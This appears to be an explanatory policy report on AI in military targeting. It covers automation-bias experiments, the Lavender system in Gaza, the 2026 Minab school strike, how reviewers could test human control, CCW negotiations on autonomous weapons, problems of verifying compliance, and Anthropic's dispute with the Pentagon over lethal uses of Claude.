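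Two of those researchers had earlier run an experiment on both mistakes. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge by the shape of the wings and tail, which were partly hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers said the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, described that source as extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

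Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, those with the least background in AI switched about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people who knew a little more and 16 percent among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

Changing an answer could be the right choice, since much of the advice was correct. Participants averaged 2.65 right answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. So the experiment is better evidence of who defers to a machine than of how much harm results.

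In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 percent for the other group. Those percentages include trials where the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the other group, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

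This result is encouraging about training, which the researchers suggest is the likely explanation. But the two groups took the test three years apart, and the cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice against the other group's 52. The cadets were also taking an introductory course, and no lives depended on their answers, so the result may not hold for officers twenty hours into a battle.

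The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which probably overstates their distrust. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, close to the 524 expected if it included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). If it did, it counted cadets as rejecting the advice even when they had already identified the aircraft correctly and had nothing to change.

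Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the source was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, but the researchers take the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting tested systems more would be sensible outside the laboratory, where they ought to be better. Operators may, however, scrutinize a weapon less because it has passed a strict review. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

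Neither experiment tested whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning. Such failures may matter more in targeting, where an analyst may trust the software to flag a school or hospital near a target.

### Lavender and the arithmetic of fast review

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that an Israeli AI program called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Lavender did not fire weapons, so it was a decision-support system. According to Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), officers did not have to check why the program had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was a man. In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover also cites reports of a known error rate of 10 percent and 37,000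 potential targets.

The Israeli army disputes this. It told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack" (quoted in *Expedient or Reckless?*, Opinio Juris, 2024). It also said analysts must examine each target independently (reported in *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, The Conversation).

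The army's reply describes what its rules require, while the allegation concerns what officers did, so both could be true. The allegation rests on six unnamed officers, as The Washington Times (2024) noted, and the 20-second figure comes from one person's account of their own habits. Later retellings have made the figure sound more general. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* attributes it to "intelligence officers" rather than to one person. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later Washington Post reporting, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected how much certainty commanders required. If so, the main problem lay with whoever set the required level of certainty. Records of how long officers spent on each target might settle the matter, but none are public.

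The figure is still useful for working out what fast review can achieve. The example here is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened in Gaza. At 20 seconds a target, one reviewer checks 180 an hour and gets through 1,000 recommendations in about five and a half hours. If 10 percent of the recommendations are wrong, and the reviewer catches 30 percent of the errors and rejects no correct targets, 970 go forward. Of those, 70 are wrong, or about 7 percent, compared with 10 percent before the review.

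| Review of 1,000 recommendations | Wrong at the start | Errors caught | Wrong targets left | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 20 seconds each | 100 | 30% | 70 | 5.6 |
| Two reviewers with independent information, 20 seconds each | 100 | 51% | 49 | 11 |
| One reviewer, five minutes each | 100 | 80% | 20 | 83 |
| Better software, more trusting reviewer, 20 seconds each | 20 | 10% | 18 | 5.6 |

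The second reviewer helps only if they can notice errors the first one missed. If both consult the same database, the number of errors left may stay close to 70. The five-minute review takes fifteen times as much work. The 80 percent figure also depends on the reviewer having something useful to do with the extra time, such as looking at new images.

With the better software, far fewer wrong targets get through, even though the reviewer catches only two. A government that cared only about how many wrong targets get through would be right to prefer this arrangement, but it could not honestly call the reviewer a safeguard.

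RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that hurried reviews probably result from automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve many targets. More training might reduce the bias, but it would do little about the pressure, which comes from commanders.

### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The strike killed more than 100 children. Estimates of total deaths vary, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) puts them at 175 or more. The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Just Security explains that US forces could lawfully attack those buildings.

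The account of what went wrong comes mostly from unnamed officials describing a preliminary US military investigation. According to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*, they say officers at Central Command based the strike coordinates on old Defense Intelligence Agency data that still listed the school as part of the neighbouring base. Sources also told The Washington Post (2026) that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that US forces failed to take all feasible precautions. That seems right if the reports are accurate, especially since the building had reportedly been a school since at least 2016.

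The Pentagon has said much less. It opened a formal investigation, but the Associated Press reported in July that more than 120 days after the strike, the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that US forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike, according to a summary in Particle News' *Pentagon probes AI role after US strike on Iranian school*.

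AI clearly played a large part in the wider campaign. According to Kahn and colleagues, Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System extensively, which gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, and US forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the Pentagon had used many AI decision-support systems to plan strikes. But no public evidence shows that Maven or any other AI system put the school on the target list. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive admitted not knowing whether or how the company's software helped select targets in Iran.

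The same mistake could have happened with paper files, but speed may have made it harder to catch, because staff who prepare thousands of strikes in a few days have little time to order new images of each building. Cooper's statement that humans approved the strike may well be true, but it does not answer the criticism. If the person who approved it saw only the outdated label, neither more time nor the authority to refuse would have saved the children without someone checking the building itself or a recent image of it.

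On September 16, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning is consistent with anonymous officials' accounts of the Minab strike, but it does not establish that AI caused the strike. By the time the witnesses testified, the House Armed Services Committee had proposed extending the Pentagon's directive to decision-support software.

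### What a review board can measure

A review board or congressional committee can check an assurance that a person is in control by asking for numbers. The simplest is the refusal rate, the share of the system's recommendations that people reject. A rate near zero over thousands of targets is a warning sign, especially if the rate drops late in a shift or when the pace increases. But a very accurate system would also produce few refusals, and a higher rate may mean only that officers know their refusals are being counted.

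The refusal rate also does not measure whether reviewers reject the recommendations that are wrong. In the illustration above, the reviewer rejected 30 of 1,000 recommendations, all of them wrong, and left 70 errors. A reviewer who rejected 30 at random would have the same refusal rate of 3 percent but would catch only about three errors and leave about 97.

Testers can address this problem by planting recommendations they know to be wrong in an exercise and counting how many the staff catch. The Defense Science Board similarly suggested that Patriot crews' training include "unbriefed surprises". A fair test needs many planted errors. If staff catch 3 out of 10, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 7 to 65 percent. If they catch 30 out of 100, the range narrows to 21 to 40 percent.

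The results will overstate how well staff catch errors if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, or if staff know that a test is under way. Testers may also plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. After Minab, an obvious kind to include is a building whose use has changed since the database entry, where only a recent image shows the change. Planting errors during real operations would be dangerous because a false target that nobody caught could lead to a real strike, so the tests should be run in exercises or with a lock that prevents firing.

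A board can also have staff record their own judgment before they see the machine's output, as participants did in the two experiments. Comparing their answers before and after shows how far the machine sways them and whether it improves their decisions. This method takes longer, though, and will miss any error that comes from data both the person and the machine rely on.

Logs can record how long each person spent on a target, which images they opened, who overruled whom and how old the data were. The age of the data may be the most useful entry, since it could prompt someone to recheck a building nobody has looked at in years. Time spent is harder to interpret, because a twenty-second final approval could follow hours of careful work by other people, and someone with a file open for ten minutes could be doing something else for most of that time. Staff will also leave files open for longer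 once they learn that the board counts minutes.

To check the stop control, the board can order a halt without notice and measure how long the weapon takes to stop. It should test with the radio link both clear and jammed, since a drill on a good link is weak evidence of how the control will work when crews are most likely to lose it. Given the F/A-18 case, the board could also ask crews during the test which mode the weapon is in and what will happen if they do nothing.

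Authority to refuse is the hardest of the five to measure. The board could compare what later happened to officers who refused targets with what happened to colleagues who approved nearly everything. But there may be too few refusals to compare, and officers who expect trouble for refusing will keep their doubts to themselves, so confidential interviews would probably reveal more than personnel files.

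Neither the Pentagon nor the Israeli army appears to have published refusal rates or results from tests with planted errors for Maven or Lavender. A legislature could ask for summary figures that omit details of particular strikes. If no such records exist, that would be a reason to doubt that the human check works.

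## Which weapons governments propose to prohibit

Many governments want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict how armies use the rest, because they doubt that human control can make every such weapon acceptable. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach.

Governments disagree about what a prohibition should add to existing law. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a government gives up no lawful weapon by agreeing to ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law. A ban on every autonomous weapon that targets people would go further, because some of those weapons might be lawful in some places.

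### The Red Cross proposal

Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It would allow the rest under human supervision, with commanders setting limits on targets, time, place and scale.

The ICRC's use of the word "explained" might rule out systems whose effects are fairly predictable but hard to explain, depending on how much explanation is sufficient. For example, engineers may have a good measure of how often an image-recognition program makes errors but be unable to tell why it mistook a particular tractor for a tank.

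The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) put its proposed ban on targeting people into treaty language. States could not develop or use autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile (the description that the software compares with its sensor data) "otherwise represents one or more persons". The first phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines. It would cover both a border gun that fires at anyone who comes near and a drone that searches for people. Another clause would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

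Besides the danger to civilians and to soldiers who surrender, the ICRC gives two other reasons for the ban. Police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire them. These are reasons to stop governments from building the weapons at all, since rules about how armies use them would not bind criminals. The strength of these reasons depends on whether a ban would keep the weapons scarce.

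### How the September 2026 text defines the weapons

The 128 states in the CCW decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" without settling whether the instrument would be binding. The group, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met for thirty days over three years. On September 4, 2026, it adopted its report, which creates no legal obligations.

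For two years the experts argued about whether the definition should cover only weapons that "identify" targets as well as select and engage them, according to *Target Selection by Machines*, a post on the Lieber Institute's blog, Articles of War. A November 2024 draft covered weapons that "identify and/or select" a target (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025). By June 2026 the definition covered only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. A government could therefore argue that its weapon is exempt because another system identifies the targets. But the definition treats "functionally integrated" components as a single weapon, which probably defeats most such arguments.

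Hours before the experts adopted the report, In den Bosch read an interpretation of the definition into the record, according to a United Nations transcript. Under that interpretation, whether a weapon meets the definition depends on what it "is capable of" doing. The group had considered tests based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them.

The Pentagon focuses more on how people use a weapon. In a statement to the Geneva talks, the United States (2020) described a missile that can find enemy tanks by itself, and counted it as autonomous only when the operator does not pick the tank. Under In den Bosch's interpretation, the definition would seem to cover the missile in both cases, because its capability is the same.

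The definition has an exception for a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained this as a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. The exception does not apply if they give the weapon only a class of targets and it decides which ones to attack. The Pentagon draws nearly the same line between one formation of tanks and any tank of a certain model, and the same doubt arises if the tanks scatter after the weapon is launched. The exception is also hard to reconcile with the capability test, because people choose a specific group when they use a weapon, not when they build it. In den Bosch asked delegates to read the provisions consistently but did not explain how.

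### What the text prohibits

The experts began 2026 with a stronger draft than the one they adopted. That earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, prohibited attacks on civilians and the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or are "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance" with the law of war. It also prohibited using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances.

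Under a further clause, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. They could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy those when they no longer needed them.

The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that In den Bosch removed the production clause on September 3. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Brazil expected later talks to return to the subject. The clause would have changed little for a government that considers its own weapons lawful, but it was the draft's most direct limit on building a weapon, as opposed to using one.

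The text became weaker still before the experts adopted it the next evening. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records many regrets about the text. Brazil regretted the absence of requirements that weapons be reliable and predictable and that people be able to trace what the weapons did. Ireland regretted the absence of references to ethics and to legal reviews after a weapon has changed. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for last-minute changes but did not name them.

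The report also dropped the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects. Brazil argued that this ban is already part of the law of war. The omission does not release states from that duty, as Panama pointed out, but it means that a lawyer cannot cite the report in support of it.

Delegates disagreed about whether the report still has two tiers. Spain and France thought it did, while Cuba complained that the tiers had gone. Both views are defensible because the report contains prohibitions, but apparently only of things that are already illegal. According to another post on Articles of War, the report does "little more than reiterate" existing law.

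### What the text requires of people

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates describing the final version spoke instead of "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes only the judgment. The United States may have found this phrase easier to accept, since its delegation had rejected the words "human control" in March. Italy said people can exercise judgment and control directly or indirectly, so a commander who sets limits before launch might satisfy the requirement. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

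Under the December draft, states should restrict a weapon's types of target, how long and over what area it operates, and how many attacks it can make by itself. The draft set no numerical maximum for duration or area. States should also keep the weapon within a defined perimeter, limit it to "military objects", and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement. Someone should be able to switch the weapon off, or it should be able to destroy or disable itself.

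The restriction on targets had been removed by July 2026, and the clause on changing the mission was removed in September. The general idea of limiting targets, duration and area is less controversial, and the same group had endorsed it in its 2023 report. Brazil considers the remaining measures a baseline. Norway thinks they are incomplete, and the ICRC called the report a "missed opportunity" because it restates general rules without giving developers and users specific guidance.

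### The person-seeking drone and the anti-radar munition

The drone that searches for "a person carrying a rifle" meets the September definition, because its users name a class and the drone picks individuals from it. The ICRC's ban would therefore prohibit it, however well it did in tests. The words "otherwise represents one or more persons" seem to cover the drone even if its manufacturer argues that the software looks for rifles and not people, since the rifle represents whoever is holding it.

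A commander might have more success with the exception for a specific group. Suppose a scout sees eight soldiers at a tree line and the commander sends the drone after those eight. The ICRC's ban would cover only weapons that meet the definition, so the commander could claim that the ban does not apply to this mission. The capability test suggests that it does, because the same drone could hunt anyone with a rifle. States that adopted both the ban and the September definition in a treaty would have to settle whether the ban covers such a mission.

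Without the ICRC's ban, whether the drone is prohibited depends on the word "incapable" in the December draft. A government could defend the drone by describing one place where its use would be lawful, perhaps a trench occupied only by soldiers in an area civilians left months ago. The government would still have to show that the drone spares soldiers who surrender. If it showed this, the drone would not be "incapable" of lawful use, and the government could build it and leave commanders to judge each launch.

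A lawyer could have used the ban on unpredictable effects to stop a nine-hour search over farmland, but probably not a forty-minute search of empty fields. The phrase "military objects" might have mattered more. A soldier is not an object, so on a literal reading that clause would have kept the drone from targeting soldiers, although it was only a recommendation.

The anti-radar munition also meets the definition, because no person picks the individual radar. But it does not target people, and a military radar is a military objective by nature, so the ICRC's proposal would not normally prohibit it.

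The crew could change that through their choice of signals. Suppose they add the signal of an enemy patrol boat's commercial navigation radar to the munition's library. Fishing boats carry the same model, so the munition could now strike one of them, and its use would violate the ICRC's restriction to targets that are military "by nature".

Otherwise, whether the munition may be used depends on how long it searches and over what area. A commander may be able to anticipate the effects of a one-hour search of a valley but not those of a nine-hour search. The December draft called for timely deactivation "and/or" a way for the munition to destroy or disable itself, so the munition could satisfy the draft with the second option even though it has no link to its crew. If the draft had used "and" alone, a munition like the Harpy would have needed a radio link or some other way for people to stop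 it.

### Where governments stand

Most of the large military powers support some kind of prohibition, but the prohibitions they propose would cover few weapons. In 2022 France, Germany and five other European states proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. In 2023 the United States, Britain and several allies proposed a text based on existing law. The table combines those proposals with what governments said in September and November 2026.

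| Government | What it would prohibit | What it wants from the talks |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Weapons and uses that existing law forbids | Voluntary norms and more work on how existing law applies |
| Russia | Nothing beyond existing law | Continued discussion, with each state choosing its own form of human control |
| China | Weapons with five "unacceptable" features | Further development of rules, under a mandate all can accept |
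| Britain | Weapons and uses that existing law forbids | Further work in Geneva that keeps broad support |
| France | Weapons completely outside human control | Possibly negotiations on an instrument, if others agree |
| Germany | Weapons completely outside human control | A "meaningful instrument" |
| Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and others | Varies, but Brazil wants to include weapons with unpredictable effects | Negotiations on a binding protocol |

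A weakness of the French and German criterion is that it would prohibit the person-seeking drone only if governments agreed on how much control is enough. A commander who chooses the drone's area and sets a time limit has some control over it, so the drone is not completely outside human control.

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new prohibitions and that autonomous weapons could bring large humanitarian benefits. The United States has made a similar argument about benefits but was more positive about the group's work. It praised the new definition and asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings and with subgroups on legal and technical questions.

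China's position sounds stricter than it is. In a 2022 working paper for the talks, China described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one with five features:

- It carries enough explosive or other payload to kill.
- No person intervenes or exercises control at any point in its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
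- It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

On the natural reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. The person-seeking drone would not be prohibited if its crew could call it back, or if its software did not learn in the field. The anti-radar munition would not be prohibited either, because it attacks only the sources of certain signals. It is hard to think of a weapon that an army would want and that this definition would prohibit, since few commanders would buy something that attacks regardless of target and cannot be stopped.

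China also described acceptable weapons, which may be highly autonomous but must stay under human control, comply with the law of war and allow people to suspend them at any time. The anti-radar munition does not meet this description either, because its crew cannot recall it. Many weapons now in service or under development could therefore fall outside both of China's categories.

Support for negotiations has grown, though the published counts measure different things. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. By August 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that the number was over 70, including 66 CCW members. In November the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist, a legal news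 service, described the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Being open to negotiations does not commit a government to any particular ban.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

At the CCW review conference that ended in Geneva on November 21, a group led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama sought a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The United States and Russia opposed the mandate, which was enough to defeat it because the CCW decides by consensus. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The United States preferred non-binding norms to a treaty, according to Jurist.

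The compromise gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and governments will decide after the drafting. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". According to Jurist, the ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately.

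The new mandate is stronger than the old one because it requires the experts to write an instrument, not just a list of elements for it. But the instrument's legal force is still undecided, and that may affect what they write. Governments that fear the text will become binding have a reason to weaken each clause, as some did over the word "shall" in September, while those that expect only a political declaration give up little by agreeing to stronger language. Both groups will take part in the meetings that start in 2027, and any member will still be able to block the result.

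States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, and in November 2025 its disarmament committee voted 156 to 5, with the United States and Russia among those opposed, for a resolution urging the Geneva group to finish its text with a view to future negotiations. Groups of willing states have also written their own treaties, including the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. India, South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the talks among several forums. Singapore argued that a treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states best able to develop and use these weapons did not join.

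## Whether restricting development would work

Governments can ban a weapon without preventing its development. The effect a ban on autonomous weapons could have depends partly on the stage at which it applies.

A ban on research would apply at the earliest stage of development and would be the hardest to write. Software that finds a tank in a video frame differs little from software that finds a pedestrian in front of a car, and universities publish the methods. A government could more easily forbid specifically military steps, such as testing target-selection software with a live warhead. Such a ban would stop official programmes, which need contracts and test ranges, but probably not a few engineers working on a laptop.

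A ban on production and fielding would keep the weapons out of depots and prevent soldiers from training with them, but governments would keep the knowledge and could start production later. The clause that diplomats dropped in Geneva in September was mostly a ban of this kind.

Restrictions on use, which make up most of the law of war, let armies keep the weapons but limit what commanders do with them. They can prevent reckless attacks by an army that takes the law seriously, but the pressure to break them is greatest when that army is losing.

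Limits on transfer slow the spread of weapons to other states and armed groups, but they work better for finished weapons than for parts. Rebecca Gordon's *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that the Russian drone that apparently killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on July 6 carried an Nvidia chip. Nvidia does not sell these chips directly to Russia, but they are apparently easy to buy on the resale market.

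### Reasons to stop the weapons early

Nuclear weapons require uranium or plutonium, which are hard to get, while a drone that picks its own targets needs a camera, a small computer and software that anyone can copy for free. Once one army has paid to develop and test that software, others can steal, buy or capture it. Supporters of a ban want to act before this happens.

Opponents reply that the parts are already on sale, so restraint by law-abiding states would not keep the weapons scarce. This is partly right. A ban could delay a drone that reliably distinguishes soldiers from farmers, because developing one would take years of work and a lot of money. It would do less to delay a crude version, which is good enough for an armed group that does not care whom it kills.

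Supporters also worry that fighting could escalate before governments can react. Suppose two navies send armed robot boats into the same strait. One boat's software mistakes a turn for an attack and fires, and the boats around it return fire within a second. By the time either government learns of it, dozens of boats may be sinking, and each side has to guess whether the other meant to start a war. A restriction on use could address this by requiring an officer's approval for any shot except at an incoming missile. But each navy would suspect the other of dropping the rule as a crisis grew, because the side that fires first may win.

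Limits on use are also easy to abandon once stocks exist. The United States never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but in 2022 it promised not to use or export them except to defend South Korea, while keeping about three million. In November 2024 the Biden administration approved sending some to Ukraine, which was short of infantry and losing ground. That may have been the right decision, but the promise lasted less than three years, and the United States would have found it harder to break if it had kept no mines.

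### Reasons for doubt

The most common objection is that rivals would cheat. The harm to a government that gave up the weapon depends on how quickly it could catch up. If its army already has hundreds of thousands of piloted drones and can make them autonomous with new software, a cheating neighbour may gain only a few weeks' advantage. But the army could catch up that fast only if it had already developed and tested the software, so governments will be much more willing to give up production than research.

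Another objection is that defences against missiles and drones need autonomy. Most proposals, including the Red Cross's, would allow these defences because they attack objects. But an interceptor built to chase drones could probably chase a helicopter or a car if someone changed its target descriptions. An exemption for defensive weapons would therefore let armies legally build much of what they would need for attack.

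Opponents also argue that better guidance spares civilians. An artillery shell may land a hundred metres from the tank it was aimed at, while a guided munition hits the tank. Supporters of a ban can accept this but reply that the homing drone is just as accurate when a person chooses the target. Greater accuracy may also lead commanders to attack more often. If each strike harms half as many civilians but an army carries out three times as many, civilian harm rises by 50 percent.

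### Why compliance is hard to check

The same drone can home on a vehicle chosen by its operator or find a target automatically, depending on its software. In the first case, tracking software follows the vehicle that the operator marked. To make the drone select targets automatically, a programmer adds a detector that scores every object in the picture against a description and passes the best match to the same tracker. If the processor is fast enough, the hardware doesn't need to change, and technicians could install the new software on thousands of drones in a few days.

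This creates a problem for the definition the Geneva experts adopted, which depends on what a weapon can do. If a drone that could run such a detector counts as autonomous before the software is installed, the definition covers a large share of modern drones. If it does not, a government can pass an inspection and install the software afterwards.

Sampling does not solve this. If 5 percent of the drones in a large depot carry forbidden software, inspectors who examine 60 at random have a 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent, chance of finding at least one that does. That would be a good result for chemical weapons, which take time and equipment to make, but software can be changed soon after the inspectors leave. Even to learn what the drones could do on the day of the inspection, they would need to read the code. Few armies would let foreigners read it, since it would show them how to defeat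 the weapon.

Another proposed answer is for each control station to keep a sealed log of the software version, the target the operator marked and the time of the attack, with digital signatures that expose later editing. A government could cheat by launching illegal drones from stations that keep no logs, but logs could help an honest government show, after a suspicious strike, that a person had picked the target. They would also be useful to its own commanders and courts.

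Inspectors can check physical features more reliably than code. The Harpy can search for nine hours and has no link to its crew, so anyone who examined the hardware could tell that no operator chooses its targets. A treaty could forbid armed drones that fly for more than, say, an hour without a working link, and a government would struggle to hide a large force of them. Small drones are more difficult. A treaty could require them to have a separate circuit that arms the warhead only on an operator's signal, but a soldier could bypass the circuit with a soldering iron. Jamming would also disarm the drone, which is the problem armies want autonomy to solve.

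Inspection could probably deter large-scale cheating with big, distinctive weapons, but not with small drones. This is a serious weakness, though governments have banned other weapons without much inspection.

### Blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines

In 1995 CCW members adopted a protocol against lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It forbids using or transferring them but does not explicitly forbid developing or making them. More than a hundred states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China, while Iran and North Korea remain outside. The Pentagon renounced such weapons the same year, and a Chinese company that had been marketing one reportedly stopped making it. No army is confirmed to have used one in battle since.

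The protocol on blinding lasers is the best evidence that governments can stop a weapon before it spreads, even without inspectors. But armies gave up very little by accepting it, and autonomous weapons are worth much more to them than blinding lasers were. They kept lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, and a soldier close enough to blind an enemy can usually shoot instead.

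Anti-personnel mines are a closer comparison because armies had used them for decades and valued them. The 1997 treaty forbids developing, making, stockpiling, transferring and using them, and sets deadlines for destroying stocks. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas did not.

The treaty still changed a good deal. Its members destroyed more than 55 million mines, legal trade nearly ended, and the number of countries producing mines fell from over fifty to about a dozen. According to the Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by campaigners, recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from roughly 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013. They rose again to more than 6,000 in 2024, after wars in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine, where Russia has laid mines across much of the front.

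Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026, all citing the threat from Russia. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a country at war withdraw until the fighting ends.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would probably have similar results. Most states would join, including many that never planned to buy such weapons, and trade in them would shrink. The states with the strongest armies would stay out, and the members under most threat would be the most likely to leave. Software is also harder to recognise than mines, so a member that cheated would be less likely to be caught. This record supports a ban as a way to reduce the number of such weapons and of countries that make them, but it gives a country bordering Russia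 little reason to expect that Russia would obey.

### What armies in Ukraine want from autonomy

The war in Ukraine is the best test of how much armies want autonomous weapons, because jamming is so common there. Kateryna Bondar wrote for CSIS in March 2025 that self-navigating drones hit their targets about 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for drones that depend on a pilot throughout. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about 1.3 self-navigating drones per hit (1/0.75), compared with 6.7 piloted ones (1/0.15). Neither range comes from a controlled trial, and makers benefit from high numbers, but even half the improvement would be worth paying for.

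Ukraine's purchases of AI-enhanced drones were modest at first. Bondar estimated that it bought about 10,000 in 2024, when it made around two million drones in all. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, paid for by the Pentagon. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small piloted drones that year, so the kits would have equipped fewer than 1% of them.

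These kits produce homing drones like the one in the six example weapons, so a ban on machines that choose their own targets would not affect them. Both armies also get around jamming by flying drones on a spool of optical fibre. No jammer can interrupt the cable, and the pilot sees the target until the drone hits it.

The two armies, then, have mostly bought drones that still work under jamming, with people choosing the targets. A ban that exempted homing and cable-guided drones would handicap Ukraine less than opponents of restriction often suggest. The handicap would be greater for attacks beyond the reach of a cable and in a war with too few pilots. The strike in Zaporizhzhia appears to have been a Russian test of drones that need no pilot, so the demand for full autonomy may be growing.

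### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also try to restrict autonomous weapons by refusing to supply them. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the US military, according to documents described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

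That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given the harm a mistake could do. Anthropic therefore based its objection on the limits of its current models and did not rule out autonomous weapons permanently.

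On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining essential goods, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal supply-chain-risk designation on March 3 under two procurement laws, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Yet on March 4, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

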